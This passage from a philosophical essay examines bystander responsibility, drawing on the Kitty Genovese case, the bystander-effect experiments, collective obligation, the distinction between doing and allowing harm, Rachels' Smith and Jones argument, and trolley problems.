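Much of the well-known story about the murder of Kitty Genovese in March 1964, supposedly the best-known example of this kind of reasoning, is wrong. Two weeks after the murder, the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour while a man stabbed her in three separate attacks, and that none had phoned the police until she was dead. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) compared this report with the trial transcript and other records. Five neighbours testified. Three had seen Genovese with her attacker, Winston Moseley, but none of the three reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, apparently not fighting, and went back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley, who ran away. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily around the corner, out of the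 witnesses' sight.

Genovese was attacked twice, not three times, and the second attack was in a stairwell where only one known witness could have seen it. A man who was fifteen at the time later swore that his father had phoned the police after the first attack, though Manning and colleagues grant that such late accounts can't settle the matter. She was still alive when the police arrived.

Some of the witnesses may still be to blame. One of the prosecutors believed many people had heard the screams, and said two witnesses had behaved so badly that calling them to testify might have distracted the jury. But we have no good evidence that 38 people knew what was happening and chose to do nothing.

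The newspaper's version nevertheless led to a good experiment. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In these, one speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Some students believed nobody else could hear this, while others believed one or four more students were listening. They had no way to find out what the others were doing.

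| Other listeners | Students | Reported it before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did.

The victim needs at least one person to help. If each of n people independently helps with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the figures in the table, this is 85% for one listener and about 84% for five, so by the end of the seizure the victim would have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, even though each of the five was less likely to help. But help would have come more slowly with five listeners. Darley and Latané calculate that after 45 seconds the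 victim's chance of having received help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

Many later experiments found the same tendency. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), the psychologist Peter Fischer (not the Fischer who wrote about the sharks), Krueger and colleagues combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. They found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when a perpetrator was present, as on our platform. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Peter Fischer's group in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that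 people recognize an emergency more quickly when it is obviously dangerous.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analyzed 219 street-camera clips of real conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and an average of 3.76 people intervened out of about 16 present. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.10.

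These findings are compatible with the seizure experiment. Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether each person becomes less likely to help when others are around, and their averages suggest that about three quarters of the bystanders did nothing that the coders could see. Their definition of intervening was broad enough to include calming gestures, and they counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including any friends. But the clips had no sound, so the coders couldn't hear anyone who shouted or said he was calling the police. The cameras covered city centres with many bars, and people may behave differently elsewhere.

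### Does the crowd excuse anyone?

Other people's presence can excuse a bystander if it gives him good reason to think his help isn't needed, for example because he sees someone talking to the police or three people already holding the attacker down. So we can't assume that everyone who did nothing in the street footage was at fault.

The students in the seizure experiment had no such reason, because they couldn't tell whether anyone else had done anything. Those who thought others were listening said afterwards that they had been aware of the others but not influenced by them. If that is true, they can't excuse themselves by saying they were leaving it to someone else. It probably isn't quite true, given how strongly group size affected their behaviour. But an influence that a person doesn't notice isn't a reason he acted on, so it explains his inaction without justifying it. If the students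 had been leaving the matter to whoever was best qualified, we might also expect them to have held back more when they thought the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards, but they didn't. However, only five students were in that condition, and reporting a seizure takes no medical skill.

The people who never reported the seizure don't seem to have been callous. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to help. That makes them better people than someone who watches without caring, and it is a good reason to blame them less, but they could have opened the door at any time.

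Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) suggest that the presence of others increases a bystander's distress, and that reflexes such as freezing then take over. Someone who really can't move, like the terrified stranger, has an excuse. But a tendency to freeze doesn't make someone unable to move, and most of the students in the largest groups eventually got up.

Perhaps the best argument for leniency is that so many ordinary people fail to act. If most of us would have sat there, acting must be harder than it looks from outside, and we should be careful about condemning those who did nothing. This argument has some force for an ambiguous noise over an intercom, but less for a beating in plain view, where the street footage suggests that someone usually does step in.

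### Failing to organize

If it takes three people to stop the attacker, as in the earlier version, and there is no alarm and nobody has a phone, each of the five onlookers can truthfully say that he couldn't have stopped the beating while the others stood still. If a person is responsible only for what he could have prevented, then none of them seems responsible, although together they could easily have stopped it.

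Virginia Held discussed a similar case in 1970, in which a few strangers in a subway car watch a bully beat a defenceless person. According to Doan, Held argued that even a "random collection" of individuals can be morally responsible for not acting collectively when any reasonable person could see what the group should do. When that isn't obvious, she argued, the strangers can still be to blame for not forming a group that could decide what to do.

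A natural objection is that five strangers on a platform can't decide anything as a group, so we can't blame them as a group. According to *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, most explanations of Held's case place the obligation on the collective but address the moral demand to someone else who can deliberate, such as the individuals in it. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* argues instead that unorganized strangers can be a suitable target of blame if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. Our onlookers seem to have it, since anyone can see that three of them need to grab the attacker.

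We can explain part of Held's conclusion without blaming a group. Each onlooker could have shouted "help me hold him" without anyone's cooperation. If two others would have helped, that onlooker could have stopped the beating. If they would have ignored him, he is like the witness with the cut telephone line, who is to blame for not trying to call but not for failing to get through.

This explanation doesn't work if *every* onlooker would have ignored the others. Then none of them could have stopped the beating even by shouting, but it would be absurd if nobody was responsible for letting it continue because they were all so callous. Sartorio (2023) returns to cases like this, in which people who aren't coordinating make a difference together but not individually. She thinks they are clearly responsible, but finds it hard to see how their causal contributions could make them so. Holding the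 group responsible would avoid the absurdity, but we would still have to say what follows for its members, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* treats as a separate controversy.

Whatever the answer, the group's blame doesn't automatically pass to everyone in it. Suppose one of the five shouted for help while the others did nothing. He belonged to the group that failed to stop the beating, but it would be unfair to blame him for that. None of the other four could have stopped it alone either, but unlike him, they didn't try.

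## Where does letting a harm happen end and doing it begin?

The attacker broke the man's ribs, and the five onlookers, however badly they behaved, let him do it. Philosophers call this the difference between doing harm, which is bringing it about, and allowing harm, which is letting it happen when one could have prevented it. The attacker moved and the onlookers kept still, but that may not be what separates doing harm from allowing it.

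Two well-known examples suggest that the difference between doing harm and letting it happen doesn't depend on whether a person moves. Philippa Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it, rather than merely letting something else spoil it. Jonathan Bennett imagined a donor who phones an attorney to cancel a regular payment, so that a starving child dies. The donor makes the call, yet he seems to let the child die rather than kill it. Anyone who thinks the difference is movement has to say that the actor merely allowed the play to go badly and that the donor killed the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about how to classify both cases.

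Intention doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it either. A driver can run someone over and kill her without noticing, and a man can deliberately let a child drown to inherit the child's money. Certainty doesn't distinguish them, since a poisoner kills his victim even if the poison had a one in five chance of failing. We also shouldn't define doing harm as whichever kind of conduct is worse. People sometimes kill permissibly in self-defence, and parents who let their children starve do something appalling. Such a definition would settle in advance whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, which ought to be an open question.

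### How the agent is related to the harm

Foot thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asked how the agent was related to that sequence. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, uses cases from Bennett about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. We can extend these cases to cover all four of Foot's relations.

- Someone *initiates* the sequence if he pushes the parked vehicle and it rolls over the edge.
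- He *sustains* it if the vehicle is slowing to a halt and he gives it another push.
- He *enables* it if he kicks away a rock that would have stopped the rolling vehicle.
- He *forbears to prevent* it if he could put a rock in the vehicle's path but doesn't.

Foot counts initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and enabling or forbearing to prevent one as allowing it. This explains her example of the actor and Bennett's example of the donor fairly well. The donor enables the child's death by removing something that was preventing it. Woollard suggests that the actor's absence initiates a very short sequence that ends with a spoiled performance.

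Warren Quinn objected to Foot's account with the case of a man who always lights his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man clearly let his neighbour die, but no fatal sequence seemed to be under way when he left. Samuel Rickless replies that there was one, consisting of the worsening weather, the neighbour's frailty and the neighbour's inability to light the furnace. Most people would probably agree, but as Woollard says, we still need to know why the cold is part of the fatal sequence and the man's failure to light the furnace isn't. If the answer is that failures are never part of such sequences, Foot's account becomes the view that inaction is what matters, which she rejected.

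In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) accepted that the contrast between action and inaction is basic. On his account, a person does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if his most direct contribution is an inaction. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. Suppose the stranger was texting during the beating. His texting helps to explain the broken ribs only because it explains why he didn't press the alarm, so his most direct contribution is his failure to press it.

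This correctly distinguishes the stranger from the attacker, but only because we already know that pressing an alarm is an action and not pressing it isn't. Bennett complained that Quinn never says what makes the difference. We could describe a punch as a failure to keep one's fist still. Quinn's account also seems to imply that the donor killed the child, since telephoning is an action. Quinn thought special amendments might deal with some withdrawals of aid, but he didn't say what they were.

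### What else he could have done

Bennett drew the line without relying on the word "action". Roughly, a person does harm if most of the ways he could have behaved at the time would not have led to it, and otherwise he allows it. Pouring salt on a slug counts as doing harm, because most of the other things you could have done would have left it alive. If you fail to move a slug out of the path of a car, you allow harm, because most of the other things you could have done would also have left it there to be run over. Similarly, the stranger allowed the man's ribs to be broken, since they would still have been broken if the stranger had whistled, read a newspaper or gone home.

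Quinn invented two cases to test this.

- If Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Any movement at all will prevent it.
- If Henry moves at all, a motion detector will set off the bomb. Bill is safe only if Henry stays still.

In the dust case, nearly everything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's test he kills Bill if he sits still. In the motion-detector case, nearly everything he could do would lead to Bill's death, so on the same test he merely lets Bill die if he waves his arm. Most people would say the opposite in both cases.

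Bennett replied that we are so used to situations in which keeping still changes nothing that we assume a motionless person is only allowing things to happen. He described someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates. We would naturally say that he suffocated her. The example makes Bennett's verdict about the dust easier to accept, but it is little help with the motion detector case, where a man waves his arm and somebody is blown up.

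The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder raised a different problem with a version of the assassin and his backup. Sassan shoots Victor but could have saved him by shooting the backup, Baxter. Most of what Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan merely let Victor die. Bennett answered that we should ask about Victor's dying *at that moment*, which most of Sassan's alternatives would have prevented. But Howard-Snyder can change the story so that Baxter would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment, and Sassan would still obviously be the killer.

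In her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard traces the problem to the assumption that anyone who does or allows a harm must make a difference to whether it occurs. The same assumption kept the counterfactual test of causation from counting the assassin's shot as a cause, and it affects every test that compares the actual harm with what would have happened if the agent had been absent, asleep or busy with something else.

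Woollard thinks such tests can still help if we apply them to the agent's conduct instead of the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. But it would still be true that he didn't shoot Baxter, so not shooting Baxter is an inaction. This gives Quinn some of the explanation he was missing. It also deals with Shelly Kagan's case of a king who refuses food to a younger brother who has squandered his inheritance. If the king had never existed, the brother would have taken the throne and eaten well, but it would still be true that the king didn't feed him, so this too is an inaction. But the donor's telephone call counts as an action, so the test doesn't settle whether he killed the child or let it die.

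### Part of the sequence

Woollard's account develops Foot's. A person does harm if his conduct is part of the sequence that leads to it, and allows harm if his conduct is not part of that sequence but he could have stopped the harm. Sassan did harm because the sequence that actually killed Victor ran from Sassan's finger to the bullet to the wound. It doesn't matter that Baxter could have started another sequence.

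Whether conduct is part of the sequence can't depend only on whether it causes the harm, because many theories of causation count the stranger's inaction as a cause. Woollard adds that the distinction applies even where the link isn't causal. In an example of Bennett's, a woman who reports people to the Gestapo *puts* them in danger, while a woman who declines to lie about where they are hiding *leaves* them in danger. Neither woman's behaviour causes the danger in the way a push causes a fall. Given what the Gestapo wants to do, her behaviour is part of what their being in danger consists in.

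Doing harm also does not require a chain of positive events, or a transfer of energy from the agent to the victim. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch that was holding back a spring. The gunman contributes by removing an obstacle, yet shooting someone is a clear case of doing harm.

Woollard tentatively suggests the following rule. A person merely allows a harm if he is relevant to it only through something that was absent or that he didn't do, unless this involves removing a barrier that

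1. does not use his own resources, and
2. is in use to prevent the harm.

A gun's safety catch is there to stop the gun from going off, so removing it is doing harm. By the same rule, if a rock that happens to be lying on a slope would stop a vehicle from crashing, someone who kicks the rock away only lets the vehicle crash. If the vehicle's owner had put the rock there to stop the vehicle, kicking it away would be wrecking the vehicle. It is surprising that the rock's history makes such a large difference.

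Foot's actor is also a problem for the rule. He is relevant to the spoiled performance only because he didn't turn up, and he didn't remove any barrier. Taken literally, the rule seems to imply that he merely allowed the performance to go badly, but Woollard describes him as initiating the sequence. Perhaps a performance is special because it consists of what the actors do. Woollard says that her 2008 account is incomplete. In later work, she distinguishes "substantial" facts, which are suited to being part of a sequence, from facts that are normally mere conditions for one. The absence of a barrier can count as substantial if the barrier belonged to the victim.

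### Nets and respirators

Jeff McMahan's best-known example concerns a man who jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net below to catch him. While the firefighter's back is turned, the man's enemy takes the net away, and the man dies. In another version, the firefighter himself moves the net to catch two people jumping from a different building. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the man and the firefighter lets him die. Similarly, he thinks an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, but a doctor who switches it off with official approval allows the patient to die. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, calls this view of the doctor's act the Standard View.

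These are all cases of enabling, because someone removes a barrier that would have stopped a harm already under way. Two views about doing and allowing harm have implications here that are hard to accept. Philosophers usually take Foot to have held that enabling is always a way of allowing harm, which implies that the enemy merely lets the man die. Quinn's unamended account counts every harmful action as doing harm, which implies that the doctor kills the patient.

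McMahan therefore holds that a person who removes a protection merely allows harm if and only if he provided it and it either needs something more from him to keep working or is not yet operating. The firefighter merely allows harm when he removes the net, because he provided it and it hasn't yet caught anyone, although it stands up by itself. The doctor also merely allows harm, because he acts for the hospital in withdrawing a treatment that the hospital must keep providing. The enemy provided neither the net nor the respirator, so he does harm when he removes either.

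Rickless, who counts all enabling as allowing, thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passer-by moved the net from under one man to save five others, Rickless would say that the passer-by merely let the one die. He may be partly right, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people's moral opinion of an act affected whether they classified it as doing or allowing. But Woollard describes two cases in which a private citizen moves a net from under the falling man to save his own wife. Woollard thinks the citizen merely allows the death if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to the falling man. This contrast is hard to deny, and malice can't explain it because the motive is the same in both cases.

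It is less clear that the contrast is between doing and allowing. Woollard grants that if the citizen took away his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. She explains this by saying that we also care whether someone acted or failed to act. If so, the reactions that are supposed to support the line between doing and allowing may sometimes be responses to that difference instead. McMahan says in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) that as we get clearer about the distinction, the intuitions it supports may seem less well grounded than we would like.

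A gallows case poses a problem for McMahan's three factors. A hangman pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor, and an innocent man hangs. If the hangman owns the trapdoor, he provided the barrier, and it arguably needs the continued use of his property, so the factors may imply that he merely lets the man die. Rickless answers that the hangman initiates a new threat, because nothing was killing the man before. McMahan could perhaps say this too, but the verdict would then depend on whether a threat already existed, which was the difficulty with the freezing neighbour.

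Suppose one of the onlookers on the platform covers the alarm with his hand so that another traveller can't press it. He didn't provide the alarm, so McMahan's account implies that he does harm. If all enabling is allowing, he merely allows it. Both descriptions seem wrong. He plainly did more than let the beating continue, but it would be odd to say that he broke the man's ribs.

Several philosophers conclude that there is a third category besides doing and allowing. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and argues that how we should judge it depends largely on who has a right to the resource. We may need to know who owned the net to judge the man who moved it, but who owns the platform doesn't affect how we judge the beating. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use "enabling" for cases in which a person's action is relevant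 to the harm but no complete causal process connects the two. Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer also claim to have experimental evidence that people treat removing a barrier as different from both doing and allowing.

A third category, enabling, fits the onlooker with his hand over the alarm better than doing or allowing does. But Barry and Øverland's definition of enabling has to account for Schaffer's gun, which fires by releasing a catch. If releasing the catch breaks the causal process, shooting someone would be a case of enabling. If it doesn't, they need to explain why taking away a net does. Hall avoids this problem by looking at rights to resources, but then people who disagree about who was entitled to the net will also disagree about how to classify moving it.

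### The train and the teapot

A person's own property or earlier conduct can also make it unclear whether they did a harm or let it happen. In another of Quinn's cases, you are on a train to save some people from drowning when you notice a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train but don't, because you want to reach them. Quinn thinks you kill the man although you do nothing, because the train is acting for you by taking you where you want to go. If you had left the brake alone for some other reason, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping the train, you would only have let him die.

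Quinn's account is partly right. If a man's dog attacks a traveller on the platform, and he doesn't call it off because he wants the traveller's seat, it seems too weak to say that he lets the dog bite. But the account makes the difference between killing and letting die depend on what the passenger wants. Suppose two passengers sit beside the same brake and leave it alone while a man dies, one because he is in a hurry and the other because he is too absorbed in his novel to get up. On Quinn's account, only the first kills him. Since we can kill people without intending to, it is odd that a passenger's purpose should turn his inaction into killing, although it may well affect how much we blame him. The same question arises when a machine carries out someone's plans and he declines to stop it.

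In the poisoned-teapot case, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot in the morning. A man drinks from it every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. If she says nothing, what she did in the morning becomes a killing, though her silence isn't itself one. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. Ingmar Persson has asked how we should judge such cases, as has Jason Hanna in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015).

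Hanna argues that her silence is neither plain allowing nor plain doing. Suppose she has time either to warn the man or to save five strangers from drowning, but not both. If her silence would merely allow one death, she should presumably save the five, as we would say of anyone choosing between two rescues. But it seems she must warn the man. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a narrow mountain road. If failing to warn the five were the same as killing them, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should drive over the one, but it seems she mustn't.

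Persson thinks these judgments rest on two ideas that are hard to defend. One is that we should be especially concerned about harm that comes from us, which he finds repulsively self-indulgent because other people's victims matter just as much. The other is that what we do now has a special importance that what we did this morning lacks, which he finds mysterious. He originally put his objection as a paradox: if doing harm is forbidden where allowing it is permitted, then the poisoner's silence is both forbidden and permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* point out that most defenders of the distinction contrast doing harm with *merely* allowing it, and the poisoner does more than merely allow the death.

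In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh prefers to treat these cases as unusual ways of allowing harm, with a further argument for why the agent's own part in it matters. A role duty could supply that argument, because a person who creates a danger has a duty to protect others from it. This explains why the poisoner has a stronger reason than a stranger to warn the man, and why she still may not drive over someone to do so. Likewise, the guard has a duty to raise the alarm but may not throw a passenger onto the tracks to reach it. The poisoner owes her duty to the man who will drink the tea, so she can act on it without being preoccupied with her own innocence.

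For the explanation to work, this duty must be strong enough to outweigh five lives, and few duties are. Unruh thinks our judgment would be the same whether the woman had put the poison in the teapot carelessly or because it was the only safe place to hide it from a murderer. But in the second case, it is less obvious that she should let five strangers drown. The explanation also doesn't fit all of Persson's cases. In one, a man with his finger on a trigger feels the finger start to spasm, and the gun will kill someone unless he suppresses the spasm. He may have done nothing earlier to create the danger, apart from holding the gun, but letting his own finger fire it still seems different from failing to stop someone else's.

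Unruh describes a harder case of Hanna's. Last week a woman started something that was about to kill five people. She has just pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person. A second button would undo the effects of the first, so that the one lives and the five die. Hanna thinks people who believe the woman was wrong to press the first button should presumably tell her to press the second, because it would be strange to forbid her to start the process and then let her leave it running. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that the woman may have no right to put them back in danger. The woman created both threats, so a duty to protect people from dangers of one's own making doesn't determine which button she should leave alone.

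These cases are artificial, but Unruh points out that governments face similar ones when they fund coal-fired power stations and can still prevent some of the damage decades later. The attacker on the platform may face one within minutes if he walks away while his victim is bleeding to death. He can still press the alarm, and if he doesn't, his blows will have killed the man.

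## Is doing a harm worse than letting it happen?

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let him die. We let people die when we don't give to famine relief, and *Killing and letting die* (2001) observes that we may feel somewhat guilty about this but don't consider ourselves murderers. Some philosophers defend the Equivalence Thesis, which holds that killing and letting die are equally bad. They need another reason to think worse of murderers than of people who don't give.

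Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, gave the best-known argument for this view. He criticized a rule, endorsed by the American Medical Association in 1973, that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but must never kill one. His first example was a man dying of throat cancer, in pain that no treatment can relieve, who asks his doctor to end it. If the doctor merely stops treatment, the man may suffer longer than if the doctor gives him a lethal injection. Rachels thought many people accept the rule anyway because they believe killing is worse in itself than letting someone die, and he imagined two men to test this belief.

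Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he sneaks into the bathroom, drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and sneaks in with the same plan, but as he enters, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

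The argument is then as follows.

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his cousin die.
2. Jones behaves no better than Smith.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Jones would have behaved better than Smith.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Jones could protest that he only stood there, but Rachels thinks this is "no defense at all". He thinks people commonly believe killing is worse than letting someone die because of the cases they hear about. Most killings in the newspapers are terrible murders, while the people we hear about who let someone die are usually doctors acting out of kindness. The murderers' motives make those killings worse, and Rachels thinks we wrongly conclude that killing itself is worse.

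The argument doesn't imply that the stranger on the platform is as bad as the attacker, because their motives are different. Jones's counterpart would be a man who came to the station with an iron bar to break the victim's ribs, found the attacker already doing it, and stood by, ready to take over if the attacker stopped too soon. Few of us would think much better of this man than of the attacker.

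### Are Smith and Jones a fair test?

Scott Hill denies that the two cases are exactly alike. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith's cousin wasn't in any danger, so Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill therefore adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and insists on killing him. Hill thinks this man acts worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

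Zak Kopeikin objected that the third man's preference for killing may distort our judgment, so he replaced that preference with a coin toss. Two men each find a cousin unconscious in the water. Neither cares whether he kills the boy or lets him drown, so each tosses a coin to decide. One gets heads and gently holds the boy under, while the other gets tails and watches his cousin drown. It is hard to see any moral difference between them.

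Hill replies in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that the coin case is a bad test because drawing attention to luck makes different acts look alike. A drunk driver who mounts the pavement and kills a family seems to have done something worse than one who mounts an empty pavement. Once we notice that only luck separates the two acts, they start to seem equally bad. So the two men with coins would seem equally bad whether or not killing is worse than letting die.

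This is a fair criticism of the coin, but Hill's third man may also have an extra motive. Jones only wants the money, while someone who insists on killing a dying boy apparently wants to be the one who kills him. Hill answers that wanting this is worse only because killing is worse. Nobody would think a murderer worse for insisting on wearing a green shirt. But a person who wants to kill may want power over his victim, and we can find that more repellent than greed without deciding whether killing is worse than letting die.

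Shelly Kagan raises a different problem, which remains even if Smith and Jones behave equally badly. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. This would be true if we judged conduct by adding up separate amounts for each factor, but Kagan sees no reason to think we do. For example, whether someone signed a contract matters a great deal if he is an adult but hardly at all if he is six, so comparing two six-year-olds, only one of whom signed, would not show that signatures never matter.

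Kagan adds that a different pair of cases might seem to prove the opposite, and one of Hill's pairs could serve as an example. Over four years, one person presses buttons to spend $3,400 on things like video games, fancy beer and dental work, when he could have pressed other buttons and saved a child's life. Another gets the same things by pressing buttons that cause a child to die. The child's loss, the person's gain and the effort are the same, yet causing the death seems far worse. If a single pair could settle the general question, Hill's would show that killing is worse than letting die, even though Rachels's would show that it is no worse.

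Smith and Jones may also seem equally bad because Jones was willing to do exactly what Smith did. If we judge them by what they were willing to do, as Khoury thinks we should, it makes no difference that only Smith had to do it. We might then judge them equally bad whether or not killing is harder to justify than letting die.

### Can a bystander lose his protection from harm?

Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent. She imagines that we could bring the drowned child back to life by killing the man responsible, and claims that it would be permissible to do this to Smith but not to Jones. If so, killing the child made Smith lose a protection that Jones still has.

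People's reactions to magical resurrections may not be very reliable, but the same question arises in self-defence. Philosophers say that someone is *liable* to a harm if he has forfeited his right against it, so that inflicting it does not wrong him. Helen Frowe holds that bystanders, meaning people who pose no threat to the victim, are never liable to harm in the victim's defence. On her view, a woman who strolls past a drowning child acts badly, but she isn't responsible for the threat to the child's life. We may harm her to save the child only as the lesser evil, and we may do her no more than moderate harm to save a single life.

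*Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* argues against Frowe with a case about a runaway cart rolling downhill towards Vicky. Abel did nothing to start the cart, but he notices a button beside him that would raise a fence and save her. He understands the situation perfectly and doesn't press the button. He isn't responsible for the threat's existence, but he seems responsible for its continuing, because it would be over if he had done what he was required to do.

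If Vicky could now save herself only by bruising Abel's finger, it is hard to believe that this would wrong him, because he was already required to accept a harm that small to save her. His refusal may also have made a larger loss necessary to save her. If someone must now bear that loss, it seems fair that he should. On the platform, suppose the stranger refuses to press the alarm, and another traveller can set it off only by throwing a bottle at it, which will cut the stranger's hand. The stranger would have little to complain about, provided that he could have pressed the alarm safely.

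Whether Abel could be liable to be killed is much less clear. Suppose Dirk, through no fault of his own, was blown against the cart and set it rolling. Frowe thinks Vicky may kill even an innocent person like Dirk to save herself from the threat he poses. Now suppose she could save herself either by killing Dirk or by shooting at the button, with a bullet that would go on to kill Abel. It would be strange if she were allowed to kill Dirk, who has done nothing wrong, but not Abel, who could have saved her with one finger. And if Abel's refusal endangered twenty people instead of one, it seems implausible that he would keep his full right not to be killed.

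Frowe worries that if we allow this, bystanders will no longer be off limits. But the argument applies only to people who knowingly refuse to prevent a serious harm when they would lose very little by preventing it, and there are few of them. Abel also still differs in an important way from people who pose threats. Dirk is innocent, but Vicky would be safe if he weren't there, whereas Abel's absence wouldn't help her at all.

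If this is right, Kamm's contrast between Smith and Jones is weaker than it looks. Jones welcomed his cousin's death and was ready to bring it about, and these features are supposed to reduce Abel's protection most. But *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* leaves open whether even such a bystander is liable to be killed when only one innocent life is at stake, so Smith may still have lost more protection than Jones.

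### Harder to justify, but no more blameworthy

Warren Quinn thought that examples like Rachels's rest on a misunderstanding. In his view, doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing the same harm, a claim philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. It doesn't follow that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die.

His comparison of break-ins shows how this is possible. The police need less reason than a neighbour to enter your home, but if they break in without good reason, they do no less wrong than a neighbour would.

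Smith and Jones had no good reason either, so to test Quinn's claim we have to give them one. Suppose that five other children are drowning nearby, and that Jones can save them only if he leaves his cousin in the water. He should probably save the five. Now suppose that Smith can save the five only by drowning his cousin. Most people think he must not do it, although he too would be sacrificing one child to save five. Quinn had this difference in mind, and it doesn't show up when both men simply want an inheritance.

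Liu separates the two claims in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*. Rachels seems to take the doctrine to mean that doing harm makes a person more reprehensible, while most of its defenders take it to mean that a much greater good is needed to make doing harm permissible. Philippa Foot, who defended the doctrine, admitted that Jones might be just as evil as Smith.

Quinn's reply seems to me to defeat Rachels's argument, at least as an argument against the doctrine.

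The distinction may still affect blame. Suppose someone threatens to break the stranger's arm if he sounds the alarm, and the attacker's arm if he stops the beating. The threat may well justify the stranger's inaction, in which case he isn't to blame. It is much harder to believe that the threat justifies the beating. The attacker may deserve less blame because he acted under threat, but he still did something wrong.

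### The bystander at the switch

If killing is harder to justify than letting die, it should usually be wrong to kill one person to save five. Foot discussed a judge whose only way to prevent a riot that will kill five innocent people is to frame an innocent man and have him executed. She compared him with the driver of a runaway trolley who will run over five people unless he steers onto a track where he will run over one. She thought the driver may steer towards the one, but the judge must not have the man killed. The doctrine explains this well, because the judge must choose between killing one person and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill one rather than five.

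Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the case so that a bystander beside the track can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. Like the judge, he must choose between killing one person and letting five die, yet most people think he may throw the switch. Most also think it would be wrong to save the five by pushing a fat man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The doctrine therefore seems right about the footbridge but wrong about the switch.

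In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander must not throw the switch. Suppose he could also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to do that, and few of us would. Stefan Fischer explains in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry* that, on Thomson's view, the man on the side track isn't required to give up his life either, so the bystander has no right to make that decision for him. Thomson compared throwing the switch to stealing someone's wallet to give the money to charity, and thought throwing the switch would be wrong even if the bystander couldn't sacrifice himself.

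Fitzpatrick replied that stealing is wrong except in exceptional circumstances, and that not wanting to give away your own money isn't one of them. A runaway trolley is an exceptional circumstance. Morality can't demand that the bystander kill himself, but he still has a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. This seems right, since a person's unwillingness to die doesn't determine what he may do to save others. If so, defenders of the doctrine have to explain why using the switch is an exception.

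Defenders of the doctrine don't have to give it up, though. Kamm imagines a case with five people on each track. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander threw the switch, because five people would die either way. But he clearly shouldn't throw it. So if he may turn the trolley from five people towards one, presumably there is still an objection to killing, but saving four more lives outweighs it.

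### What makes a body one's own

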